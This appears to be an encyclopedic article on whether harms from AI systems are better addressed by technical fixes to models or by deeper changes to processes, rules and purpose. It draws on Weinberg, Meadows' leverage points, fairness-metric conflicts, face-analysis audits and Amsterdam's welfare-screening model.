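# Technical fixes and changes of purpose in addressing harms from AI systems

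## The levels at which an AI system can be changed

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms people, those responsible for it can make changes at four levels. They can adjust the model, the part of the system that turns data into a score, a label or text. They can improve how their organisation builds and checks the system. They can change the rules for staff who use it and what happens to people afterwards. They can also reconsider whether to use such a system for that purpose at all. Critics argue that most work on "responsible AI" is limited to the first two levels and so does not address the source of the harm. Others respond that small repairs help people now, while deeper change is rare and slow.

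### Weinberg's technological fix

The debate over technical fixes is older than AI. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, named the "technological fix". *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018) traces the phrase to letters he wrote in 1965, after the Watts riots in Los Angeles. Riots seemed to come in hot weather, so Weinberg proposed that the government air-condition about 150,000 slum dwellings at a cost of $40 million. He conceded that the idea was "superficial and possibly heartless" but thought it might work.

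Weinberg (1966) soon generalized the idea in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, a speech that seven periodicals reprinted. He asked how far people could get around social problems by turning them into technological ones. He reasoned that solving a social problem requires persuading many people to behave differently, which is slow and often fails, while solving an engineering problem takes far fewer decisions. A safer car reduces road deaths without making anyone a better driver, and a desalination plant supplies a dry coast without requiring residents to use less water.

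Weinberg also anticipated most of his critics' later objections. He wrote that technological solutions tend to be incomplete and "to replace one social problem with another", and that technology would never replace social engineering. He saw its merit in widening the options and buying time for slower change.

In debates about AI, a technical fix usually means a change to a system's model, data, thresholds or filters that leaves its use and purpose as they were. This is smaller than what Weinberg had in mind, which was a new technology in place of a change in people's behaviour. A government that buys software to pick out suspicious benefit claims, when it might have simplified the rules for claiming, has chosen a technological fix in Weinberg's sense. An engineer who then adjusts the software because it flags too many innocent people is making a technical fix.

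### What responsible AI covers

Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, defines responsible AI as what people do to design, develop, deploy and govern AI systems so that they respect fundamental values and bring benefit, with as little risk of bad consequences as possible. This definition could cover almost anything, and the work done under the label is just as varied. Nabavi and Browne (2023), in *Leverage zones in Responsible AI*, sort this work by who does it. Governments publish principles and policies; in January 2021 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was tracking more than 300 AI policy initiatives. Companies release software, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, which checks datasets for bias, and templates, such as Google's model cards, which developers use to record facts about a model. Universities teach courses, standards bodies write technical guidance, and a few institutes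 certify systems.

Inside an organisation, the work consists mostly of checklists, questionnaires, impact assessments (written forecasts of whom a system may affect and how), audits, and sometimes an ethics board. Ruster counts toolkits, checklists, assessments and audits as technical approaches because they treat responsibility as a problem with known solutions that experts can apply within existing structures. Boards, staff incentives and lines of accountability are not in that group because they affect how the organisation itself works.

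### From twelve leverage points to four levels

Nabavi and Browne compare the depth of different kinds of change using a scale from the study of complex systems. In 1999 Donella Meadows, an American systems analyst, published a list of twelve leverage points, or places to intervene in a system, ranked by how much change each would bring. Several concern feedback loops. A negative loop corrects a deviation, as a thermostat does, while a positive loop enlarges it, as compound interest enlarges a debt.

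Sustainability researchers later gathered the twelve into four groups, and a table in *Conceptualizing the potential of entrepreneurship to shape urban sustainability transformations* lists the points in each. Nabavi and Browne's definitions of their four levels closely follow those of the groups, in places word for word, so the two schemes correspond as follows.

| Group of points | Meadows' leverage points, weakest first | Level in Nabavi and Browne |
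|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 12. Numbers such as taxes, subsidies and standards; 11. the size of buffers relative to flows; 10. the structure of material stocks and flows | Parameter |
| Feedbacks | 9. The length of delays; 8. the strength of negative feedback loops; 7. the gain around positive feedback loops | Process |
| Design | 6. Who has access to what information; 5. rules, incentives and punishments; 4. the power to change the system's structure | Pathway |
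| Intent | 3. The system's goals; 2. the mindset from which the system arises; 1. the power to step outside any mindset | Purpose |

Nabavi and Browne first presented their scheme in a preprint, *Five Ps* (2022). The fifth P, the problem, comes first because how people state a problem largely determines where they look for the answer. If a model keeps misclassifying cases, one team may see a parameter problem and improve the algorithm, while another may see a purpose problem and question the assumptions behind sorting people into those classes.

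The parameter level consists of the features of a system that engineers can readily modify. Changes at this level are incremental and take little effort. According to Nabavi and Browne, the visible flaw is often a symptom, and fixing it may barely change the underlying structure.

Process covers the social and technical routines people use to design, build and deploy the system. Nabavi and Browne's examples include more diverse development teams, professional guidelines and training. Changes to process help an organisation deal with problems as they arise, but can also amplify the builders' initial assumptions, good or bad. The preprint calls this first-order change, in which an organisation adapts its practices to new circumstances.

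Pathway changes alter the arrangements around the system rather than the system itself: how information flows, who sets the rules and how power is organised. They include laws on the use of algorithms, openness about where organisations use them, and measures that give consumers ownership of their data. According to the preprint, these are second-order changes, which can be expected to set up new patterns of behaviour.

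Purpose includes the goals, values and worldview that developers build into a system. According to Nabavi and Browne, it has the most potential of the four levels, and a change to it is third-order, or transformative.

Both versions also say that the levels are "not part of a fixed hierarchy of change", which is slightly inconsistent with a diagram that ranks them by leverage. The ranking comes from Meadows, and the journal version acknowledges that nobody has tested it in long-run experiments.

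The borders between the levels are also less firm than they look in a table. Nabavi and Browne put a company's ethics review board under pathway, but many boards only read documents and comment on them, which makes them one more step in the process of building a system. A board belongs under pathway once it can refuse a system, because it has then changed who decides.

The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns against the harms of social media, divides Meadows' list differently, with six levels for online platforms: design changes, internal governance, external regulation, business models, economic goals, and the beliefs of society. The Center separates the rules a company makes for itself from those a legislature imposes, whereas Nabavi and Browne put both on a single level. The distinction matters in practice because a manager can change the company's own rules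 but has to wait for a legislature to change the others.

### An invented example: scoring benefit claims

Suppose a city office pays housing benefit on 10,000 claims a year and has enough inspectors to check only some of them. It hires developers to train a model on past claims that inspectors have checked. Each record contains the claimant's details and whether the inspector found an overpayment. That finding is the target, the outcome the model learns to predict. The model then scores each new claim from 0 to 100. The office picks a threshold, say 70, and sends every claim that scores higher to an inspector.

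Suppose also that 500 of the 10,000 claims contain an overpayment. The base rate, the share of a group that has a given outcome, is then 5 per cent. With the threshold at 70, the model flags 300 of the 500 overpaid claims, or 60 per cent. It also flags 950 false positives, 10 per cent of the 9,500 correct claims. So inspectors receive 1,250 claims and find an overpayment in 300 of them, about one in four.

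Most of the model's flags are wrong, even though it leaves nine in ten correct claims unflagged, because of the base rate. Correct claims are so much more common that a tenth of them outnumber all the overpaid ones. In a city where only 2 per cent of claims contained an overpayment, a model with the same two rates would flag 1,100 claims out of 10,000, of which 120, roughly one in nine, would be overpaid.

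The example also shows the difference between an objective and a purpose, which people easily confuse. An objective is the measurable quantity that developers train a model to predict or maximise, here the chance that an inspector would record an overpayment. The purpose is what the office wants from the system, which might be to recover money. Either can change without the other. The developers could retrain the model to predict the size of an overpayment, and the office would still be using it to recover money. Or the office could keep the same model but send flagged claimants an adviser to put the claim right before a debt builds up. Nabavi and Browne do not make this distinction. Their main example of a new purpose is a social media company that stops maximising engagement, which is both a quantity a model can be trained on and a business aim.

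Nabavi and Browne use "pathway" to mean the rules, information and powers that surround the system. This covers more than the route a case follows, in which a high score leads to a flag, then a letter, an interview and a decision about payment. A manager could swap the order of the letter and the interview in an afternoon, but a right of appeal to someone outside the office is harder to create, and it changes what claimants can do when the office is wrong.

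Now suppose that complaints come in, and the office has to respond.

The quickest response is at the parameter level. The office raises the threshold to 80, and the model now flags 200 of the overpaid claims and 380 of the correct ones. False positives fall from 950 to 380, which spares 570 households, but the office now misses 300 overpayments instead of 200. The 380 households still flagged by mistake are treated as they were before.

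As a process change, the office might hire an auditor and have inspectors check a random sample of all claims, whatever their scores. The sample matters because the records contain a target only for claims that someone inspected. If inspectors spent years visiting one district more than the others, the developers may have trained the model on inspectors' habits as much as on claimants' errors, and studying the old records alone would not settle whether they did. An audit can reveal this problem, but it won't spare anyone a visit until someone acts on the finding.

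Suppose the office has also been stopping payments for six weeks during each check. A pathway change would be to keep paying until an inspector finds something, tell claimants why the office picked them, and let a caseworker overrule a flag. If the model and the original threshold stay the same, there are still 950 false positives, but each one now means an interview for the household instead of six weeks without payment.

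To change the system's purpose, the office would have to ask why it looks only for overpayments. It might decide that its job is to pay people correctly, and also search for households that receive less than they are legally entitled to. The developers would then need a new target for the model, because the old records mark only overpayments. Alternatively, the staff might find that most overpayments come from a badly worded form, rewrite the form, and stop scoring claims.

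A decision at one level therefore affects the others. Nabavi and Browne note that work at the deeper levels shapes and limits what remains to be done at the shallower ones. The office's new target is an example, since the old threshold has no meaning once the aim is correct payment. Work at a shallower level can also affect the deeper ones, as when an audit uncovers a problem that no adjustment to the model will fix.

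The preprint makes a stronger claim, that changes to parameters and processes typically bring incremental change and "allow business as usual". Incremental change lessens a harm but leaves in place the arrangement that produces it. The higher threshold in the city office fits that description, and perhaps the audit does too. Anyone who must choose a level, or judge someone else's choice, first needs to know whether real fixes and audits bring only incremental change. They also need to know who has the authority to change the pathway and the purpose, at what cost, and under what pressure anyone has done so.

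## Choosing a level: the arguments for purpose and for fixes

The charge that adjustments and audits "allow business as usual" combines several arguments, which come from different people and need different evidence. By 2019 the debate had split into two rough camps. Axios, in *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019), called them "bias-fixers", who thought engineers could correct unfair systems, and "bias-blockers", who thought AI had no place in some high-stakes decisions. The fixers' view was the orthodox one, and the big technology companies mostly agreed with it.

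### Symptoms and causes

Nabavi and Browne object that parameter changes usually treat a symptom. They give the example of a social media company whose platform spreads misinformation and extremism. Engineers adjust the models that moderate content, and users see less of the worst material. But the company still earns its money from engagement and is unlikely to back a change that cuts its revenue. The pressure that produced the misinformation remains, so the engineers will presumably have to keep correcting for it.

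The cause may also lie well outside the company. In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, the sociologist Zajko (2020) argues that society continually reproduces inequality, and that anyone who worries about AI repeating "societal bias" needs to understand how. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) warn that software a college uses to equalise admission offers across groups could become a substitute for the harder work of improving high schools in poor neighbourhoods.

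Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist at the University of Chicago, drew the opposite lesson in a 2019 New York Times column, which the Deccan Herald reprinted as *Biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people*. If human prejudice is the cause, that prejudice is the hard part to change. Training people to notice their implicit bias has a modest effect at best. Mullainathan had also studied discrimination by employers and found bias on average, but could not show that any one firm was at fault. But when he and his colleagues found racial bias in an algorithm that health systems used, they built a prototype that would remove it, as did the manufacturer. His team then offered health systems free help in building an unbiased replacement, and many accepted. In Communications of the ACM's *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, Mullainathan adds that people should worry about a biased algorithm, but should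 worry more about the state of human decision-making.

This is Weinberg's reasoning applied to software, and it has a similar weakness, which is that the result of a fix can be hard to judge even when the fix is easy to install. Fortune (2019) reported on a study of 19 start-ups that sell software for automating recruitment. The vendors say their customers' diversity figures are going up. Manish Raghavan, the computer scientist who led the study, thought that might well be true, but pointed out that recommending more people does not guarantee recommending the right ones.

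Mullainathan's example also differs from the social media example in that the manufacturer had never meant to produce biased results and wanted the flaw gone, whereas the social media company makes money from the behaviour that causes the harm. A technical fix probably works best when the flaw is a problem for the system's owner as well as for the people it harms.

Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, who study science policy, suggested a more general way to tell when a technological fix will outperform social reform. In *Three Rules for Technological Fixes*, a 2008 essay in Nature, they contrasted the great success of vaccination with the much more limited progress in teaching reading. They argued that a fix tends to work if the technology itself causes most of the desired effect, if people can agree on whether it worked, and if researchers are improving an existing technical core.

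A dictation program that mishears certain accents comes close to passing all three tests, because better training data would make it hear those speakers correctly and anyone could check that it did. The invented benefits office does worse. The model produces a score, but a household loses income because the office decides to stop payments, and no improvement to the model will change that decision. People may also disagree about how many missed overpayments are acceptable to avoid one wrongly suspended claim.

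### Diversion and legitimacy

In their 2018 essay *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum raised a different concern, that people working on bias stop asking other questions, above all whether anyone should build the system. Correcting bias can even make things worse. If engineers make a face recognition system work equally well on dark and light skin, its owner has a better tool for watching everybody. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, Powles listed five "seductive diversions" in debates about AI, including abstract philosophical puzzles, and remarked that nobody at the event had yet discussed Google, Apple, Facebook or Amazon.

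*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) makes the complaint through satire. An invented company, Logan-Nolan Industries, renders elderly people into food. Its algorithm searches social media data and photographs for old people with few friends, and drones collect them. The researchers audit the algorithm for fairness, accountability and transparency. In a test on 900 images, they find that it picks 44.6 per cent of white cisgender (non-transgender) men but only 3.2 per cent of white trans women. The company's engineers add data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, trans people and people of colour. The rates for all thirty combinations of race and gender then lie between 41.2 and 56.9 per cent.

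The results are much more even, but the algorithm has become fairer by selecting far more people. The selection rate for white cisgender men stays at 44.6 per cent, while the rates for the other 29 groups rise. The company also gives each victim ten seconds to object. Relatives have thirty days to appeal, and if they win, the company will supply another elderly person at a discount.

Keyes and colleagues then have imagined critics object that the audit treats a moral question as a fault in implementation, when the real trouble is that "they're making people into sausage". The critics add that, by collaborating, the researchers have given the company a stamp of scientific approval. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) extends the satire to language models, with a product that developers can steer towards the values of whichever society is choosing the victims.

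The satire shows that such audits are not enough, because a system can pass tests of fairness, accountability and transparency and still be monstrous. It is much weaker as evidence about real systems, since few of them have a purpose that nobody would defend. A benefits office, for example, does have to check claims somehow. An invented case also cannot show that audits keep harmful systems in use. Showing that would require comparing what organisations do with and without an audit.

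Abebe and colleagues answer that computing can expose injustice as well as hide it. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face analysis systems and found that the systems performed significantly worse on women and on people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM responded by reporting improved accuracy, which is the kind of repair Powles and Nissenbaum worried about. But more research and campaigning followed, and governments began to question, limit or prohibit face recognition in some settings. So the same measurements led to technical fixes and helped people who opposed the systems' purpose.

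Abebe and colleagues think a diagnosis of this kind is less likely than a direct repair to substitute for broader change, though it has its own risks. American regulators have a guideline that treats selecting one group of job applicants at less than 80 per cent of the rate for another as strong evidence of discrimination. Some practitioners now aim for that threshold and overlook other kinds of discrimination. Measurement can also fail to bring about change. The extent of homelessness and mass incarceration in the United States is well known, but there is still not enough will or agreement to deal with them.

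A practical reply to the charge of legitimising a bad system is that somebody else will build a worse one. Architects have argued over this, according to the British magazine Prospect. If architects who care about human rights refuse to design cells for solitary confinement, the work may go to architects who care less. The case for refusal eventually won on execution and prolonged solitary confinement. The article's writer encountered the same dilemma in AI through Chelsea Barabas, a doctoral student at MIT, whose team hoped to improve the algorithms that recommend whether to release defendants before trial. That choice is harder than the architects' because courts must decide about release with or without an algorithm, and a better recommendation might get some people released.

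The diversion argument also assumes that effort spent on one thing is lost to another. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, says explicitly that in "a zero-sum world", the money and expertise that go into ethical principles are unavailable for better work. He doesn't estimate how much would otherwise have gone to that work. Critics of technical fixes can't easily rely on his argument, because he is criticizing the dozens of published statements of principle, and the better uses of effort he recommends include balanced datasets, standard documentation of a dataset's origin and limits, and audits.

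### What the model leaves out

Another criticism is about how computer scientists define what they are fixing. They learn early to use abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this approach fails for fairness, because fairness is a property of a whole court system or labour market, not of a tool used within it. They describe five traps that this kind of abstraction can lead to.

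The framing trap is to leave out part of the system in which fairness has to hold. "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" gives the example of a score that predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Suppose the tool labels 20 per cent of defendants in each of two groups as high risk, and its makers guarantee that these rates are equal. Judges decide whether to act on the label. If they detain 90 per cent of the high-risk defendants in one group and 60 per cent in the other, and release everyone else, they will detain 18 per cent of the first group and 12 per cent of the second, even though the tool meets its makers' guarantee.

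Designers fall into the portability trap when they move a tool to a setting that works differently. Selbst and colleagues borrow an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator or pay for the electricity.

The formalism trap is to replace a contested idea with a formula. Several mathematical definitions of fairness conflict, and there is no mathematical way to choose between them. Under the law, fairness also depends on procedure, which most of the definitions leave out. For example, an employer breaks the law by firing someone because of their race, but may not by firing the same person for another reason, although the outcome is identical.

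The ripple effect trap is overlooking how people change their behaviour once a tool is introduced. Punishment, for example, has several aims, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a risk score used in sentencing estimates only how likely someone is to offend again. Judges who see these scores every day may come to give more weight to locking up dangerous people and less to the other aims. Finally, the solutionism trap is failing to consider that the best answer might involve no technology.

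Of the traps Selbst and colleagues describe, only the solutionism trap directly raises the question of purpose. For the others, they mostly want designers to study a larger system that includes the judge or the hiring manager, which is closer to a change of process or pathway. They also call most individual contributions to the field excellent on their own terms.

Abstraction can also help critics. A standard such as "the best interests of the child" gives a social worker wide discretion, and outsiders can seldom tell how the worker used it. Developers, by contrast, have to specify what a model predicts and from which data. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that, with the right safeguards, this makes discrimination far easier to detect and makes the trade-offs between competing values visible.

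Abebe and colleagues give the example of some of the same pretrial tools, which predict whether a defendant will miss a court date, although the law at a bail hearing is concerned with people who would flee or commit violence. Many defendants miss hearings because they have no transport or were confused about the date. Because the developers had to choose a definite outcome to predict, critics could identify the mismatch. But the argument works only if outsiders can see the specification, which the owners of such systems often keep from them.

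A model's design can also affect who joins the discussion. In an interview with Munn that Hendrix (2022) published as *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*, Mark Hansen of Columbia Journalism School compares several attempts to predict where crimes will happen. One company's software gave no reasons for its predictions. A research group at Rutgers University chose a simple statistical model, presumably a little less accurate, that let it explain why a place was high risk. The group then met residents to discuss the causes and what could be done besides sending a police car. The choice of model was technical, but it made a change of pathway possible.

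### Who holds power

Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in Nature in 2020 that people should ask how AI shifts power instead of whether it is good or fair. An AI system can treat every group equally and still increase its owner's power. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, 2023) analyzed more than 40,000 computer vision papers and patents from three decades. It found that the number of papers that fed into surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, and that computer vision research has contributed to more than 11,000 such patents. A patent does not show that a system is in use, and part of the rise may come from growth in the field as a whole. Still, making these models equally accurate for everyone would not reduce the surveillance.

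Ben Green, who writes on the politics of data science, wants researchers to ask whether an algorithm is a "reformist or non-reformist reform", a question Keyes and colleagues quote. A reformist reform improves matters within the existing arrangement, while a non-reformist one makes the arrangement itself easier to challenge. The distinction is useful because small changes can be of either kind. Giving claimants the right to see why the office flagged them is a small change, but it might let them discover that the office is flagging a whole district.

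Ruster maps many of these complaints onto Nabavi and Browne's levels. The literature suggests four common barriers to responsible practice. Developers may regard technology as neutral. Staff often notice problems but lack the power to act on them. Companies divide the work into modules, so nobody feels responsible for the whole. Company culture may also fail to support anyone who tries to work responsibly. Ruster finds these barriers at all four levels, but finds technical approaches only at the parameter and process levels.

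That mismatch is plausible, but it follows partly from how the categories are defined. Ruster defines technical approaches as those that work within existing structures and calls work that alters those structures "sociotechnical", so sociotechnical work reaches the deeper levels almost by definition. An audit team that gained the power to stop a launch would move from the technical category to the sociotechnical one. The map also shows only where each approach acts, not how much it achieves. Ruster cites a review that found little evidence so far that tools for putting principles into practice make systems easier to govern, but the paper gives no measured results for its six sociotechnical alternatives either.

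Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, gave the classic defence of small steps in *The Science of 'Muddling Through'* (1959). He argued that nobody can foresee all the effects of a large reform. Policymakers who make small changes can compare each one with the last, see what went wrong and correct it before it does much damage.

The argument has some force for AI, where people often fail to predict how a system will behave in use. But it depends on someone noticing the mistakes and being able to undo them. The benefits office has outcomes only for the claims that inspectors checked, so it could make a series of small changes for the worse without finding out. Selbst and colleagues also write that "code calcifies," meaning that software can become hard to change.

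### The evidence for Meadows' ranking

The case for changing a system's purpose relies heavily on Meadows' idea that deeper interventions bring more change. Her ranking of interventions has little support. Murphy (2022) points out in *Leverage Is Fractal, Relative… And What Else?* that Meadows supported it only with her long experience, a persuasive argument, and some feedback from analysts and activists. Meadows called the list "a work in progress". People have since cited it thousands of times, and several researchers have regrouped or extended it, but according to Murphy none of them has validated the original.

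Nabavi and Browne defend the list despite the lack of long-run experiments. They argue that nobody could run a controlled experiment on an entire social system, and that people's continued use of the list shows it can be useful. The list may well help people think through a problem even if its order is wrong. Researchers could test the order more modestly by comparing organisations that responded to similar harms at different levels.

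The ranking has a reasonable basis, since rules and goals restrict what anyone can do with the numbers. But Murphy adds that leverage depends on who is acting. A policymaker can change a rule far more easily than a student activist can, so the activist may do better to look for a weaker point within reach. Similarly, an engineer in the benefits office can alter a threshold but not the law on housing benefit. Suppose a new law would end all the harm but has a 5 per cent chance of passing, while a fix is certain to end a tenth of it. If the engineer can pursue only one, the fix does twice as much good on average. Meadows' strongest points are also the vaguest. She suggested that people who have no idea where to find a purpose "listen to the universe".

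Tallam (2025), in *Decoding the Black Box*, uses leverage points to argue for caution, recommending them as places where regulators and developers can achieve a lot "with minimal disruption". Tallam's examples are clear rules for handling data, wide consultation, and routine audits. Nabavi and Browne would place much of this at the process level, where they expect changes to achieve less. Both sides draw on Meadows, so appealing to leverage does not settle how deep a change needs to go.

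A wider view can also coexist with fixes. Stahl (2023), in *Embedding responsibility in intelligent systems*, shares the complaint that AI ethics concentrates on single issues and how to mitigate them, and would prefer to look at AI as an ecosystem of connected people, organisations and machines. But Stahl still holds programmers responsible for the quality of their code, and companies for what their systems do when used as intended.

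The more serious problem is circular reasoning. Nabavi and Browne call a change of purpose "transformative" in their preprint. If the word only means that the change was made at the level of purpose, then the claim that nothing else transforms a system is true by definition, and no case could count against it.

The benefits office could announce a new purpose, "paying everyone correctly", but keep the same model and threshold and still stop payments for six weeks during a check. Another office could keep its old purpose of recovering money but continue to pay people until an inspector finds something. The second office would do far more for the 950 households that the model flags by mistake. A defender of the framework could fairly answer that the first office never really changed its purpose, but that means judging the change by what happened afterwards rather than by what the office called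 it.

### Signs of more than incremental change

Judging whether a change at any level was more than incremental requires looking at both the harm and the arrangement that produces it.

It helps to start with the harm to each person affected, because totals can mislead. In the benefits office, 950 wrongly flagged households each lose six weeks of payments, a total of 5,700 weeks. Raising the threshold cuts the total to 2,280 weeks, but the 380 households still wrongly flagged each lose six weeks. Continuing payments during checks prevents the loss for every household. Comparisons between groups can also mislead. In the mulching audit, the gap between groups nearly closed while the harm grew.

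Persistence takes longer to observe. A new manager with a savings target could put the threshold back to 70 in an afternoon, and claimants might never know. A legal right to payment during checks would be harder to withdraw. The ease of reversal that Lindblom valued in small steps is a drawback here, because good steps can be undone as easily as bad ones. A fair assessment would look again after the publicity has faded and, if possible, after the people who made the change have left.

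It also matters who can now challenge or block a decision. A claimant might be able to appeal, a caseworker to overrule the model, or a board to stop a launch. Munn gives the example of an outside council that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI work, which had no power to veto a project. Formal powers are not enough. If caseworkers may overrule a flag but have five minutes for each case, they may rarely do so, and a count of the flags they overturned would show this better than the rulebook. Openness alone is not enough either, since people can have full access to a system's data and still have no way to put right what it did to them, as Munn observes in his interview with Hansen.

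The hardest thing to find out is whether something else now causes the same harm. Selbst and colleagues describe how existing groups use a new technology to strengthen their own position. When two otherwise identical hospitals introduced CT scanners, running the machines and interpreting the results became part of an existing struggle between radiologists and technicians. Taking a technology away could have similar effects. If the benefits office stops scoring claims, its inspectors may go back to relying on hunches and visit the same district as before. Counting false flags would miss this, because there would no longer be any flags. The office would have to count every household that wrongly lost its payments, including those no model had scored.

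## Correcting the model and judging the result

Raising a threshold spares some people a wrongful check, regardless of their group. A fairness correction is a technical fix with the narrower aim of spreading a model's mistakes more evenly across groups, such as men and women or citizens and foreigners.

### The steps of a correction

Developers begin by choosing which groups to compare and how to measure fairness between them. They might want the model to flag the same share of each group, to wrongly flag the same share, or to be right equally often for each group when it flags someone. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another, even though they sound similar.

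Developers can then change the data, the training or the outputs. Reweighting changes how much each training record counts. Suppose there are records for 100 citizens and 100 foreigners, and inspectors found a problem with 40 of the citizens and 60 of the foreigners. Developers can count each foreigner with a problem as 50/60 of a record and each foreigner without one as 50/40, and swap these weights for citizens. Each group then has the equivalent of 50 records with a problem and 50 without, so using signs of foreign nationality to predict problems does less to reduce the model's training error.

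Training normally adjusts a model to make as few errors as possible. In constrained training, developers leave the records unchanged but add a condition, for example that the error rates of two groups differ by no more than two percentage points, or a penalty that grows with the gap. This usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

Adjusting the outputs leaves the model itself untouched. Developers might set a separate threshold for each group, or reverse some decisions about people whose scores fall close to the line. An organisation that has bought a model it cannot open may have no other choice. (The repair of the health-care algorithm that Mullainathan's team studied was different again, because it changed what the model predicted.)

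Whatever the method, the developers then have to retest the model on records they did not use to make the correction, and preferably on new cases as they arrive.

### Why the measures conflict

In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that links the common measures of error:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses.

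The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the model correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

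Suppose a model has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 30 and 10 per cent. In the first group, 300 people have the outcome and the model correctly flags 180 of them. Since 60 per cent of its flags are correct, it must flag 300 people in total, 120 of them wrongly, which is 17.1 per cent of the 700 people without the outcome. In the second group, it correctly flags 60 of the 100 people with the outcome and wrongly flags 40 others, or 4.4 per cent of the 900 without it. A person without the outcome is almost four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group, although flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups and the model misses the same share of cases.

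Developers can remove that gap in false positive rates only by creating another difference between the groups. If they raise the second group's rate to 17.1 per cent and keep its miss rate the same, only 28 per cent of the flags in that group will be correct, compared with 60 per cent in the first. If they instead cut the first group's rate to 4.4 per cent and keep 60 per cent of flags correct in both groups, the model will find about 47 of the first group's 300 cases, down from 180.

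Jon Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016. The conflict disappears if the groups have the same base rate or the model makes no mistakes, and it shrinks as the model improves. With a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, the same two groups would have false positive rates of 2.1 and 0.6 per cent. Improving the model can therefore make things much better for both groups, even if some measures remain unequal.

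### Better accuracy in face analysis

Something like that happened with the commercial systems that Buolamwini and Gebru tested, which guess a person's gender from a photograph. Their 2018 study used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. Microsoft's system was wrong about 20.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women, IBM's about 34.7 per cent, and the Chinese company Megvii's about 34.5 per cent. All three companies released new versions within months. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August, and in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) they reported that the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 per cent for Microsoft, 17.0 per cent for IBM and 4.1 per cent for Megvii. Amazon's system, which the original study had not covered, had an error rate of 31.4 per cent for the same group.

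This correction was made to products in use, with a measured result and a rough comparison. Conditions were favourable because each photograph had a fairly settled right answer, and better training could reduce errors for darker-skinned women without adding errors for anyone else. The retest used the same photographs, so the companies could have tuned their systems to them. It also measured mistakes on a benchmark rather than harm to people in ordinary use.

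### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Welfare is harder, because the answers treated as correct come from officials' judgments. Outsiders also seldom see the results. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few government systems in operation have been independently evaluated. Amsterdam is an exception. At journalists' request, the city shared the code of a model it was building to screen welfare applications, and it later ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from releasing. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the analysis, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story behind it.

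In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each welfare application and can refer doubtful ones to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home, and payments may be delayed during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those it did investigate, avoid bias and outperform its caseworkers. It forecast savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

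The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, the model used 15 data points covering an applicant's address and housing situation, earlier benefits, assets and income. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how each data point affects the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 would go to the investigators.

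The first full test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports compared the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged applicants, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
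| Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags (false discovery rate, or 1 − PPV) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on foreigners by the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the last. It was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

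The city chose to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that a needless investigation is the harm and each group should bear it equally. This is defensible, but it can leave foreign applicants with nothing wrong more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants with nothing wrong. The figures in the table imply that about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 60 per cent of the foreign applicants counted as worth investigating. If the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of each group, that would be about 28 per cent of the Dutch applicants with nothing wrong and 37 per cent of the foreign applicants with nothing wrong. It is also unclear whether the two base rates really differed so much. The city admitted that deciding which cases were worth investigating was partly subjective, so the records may reflect caseworkers' suspicions as well as applicants' errors.

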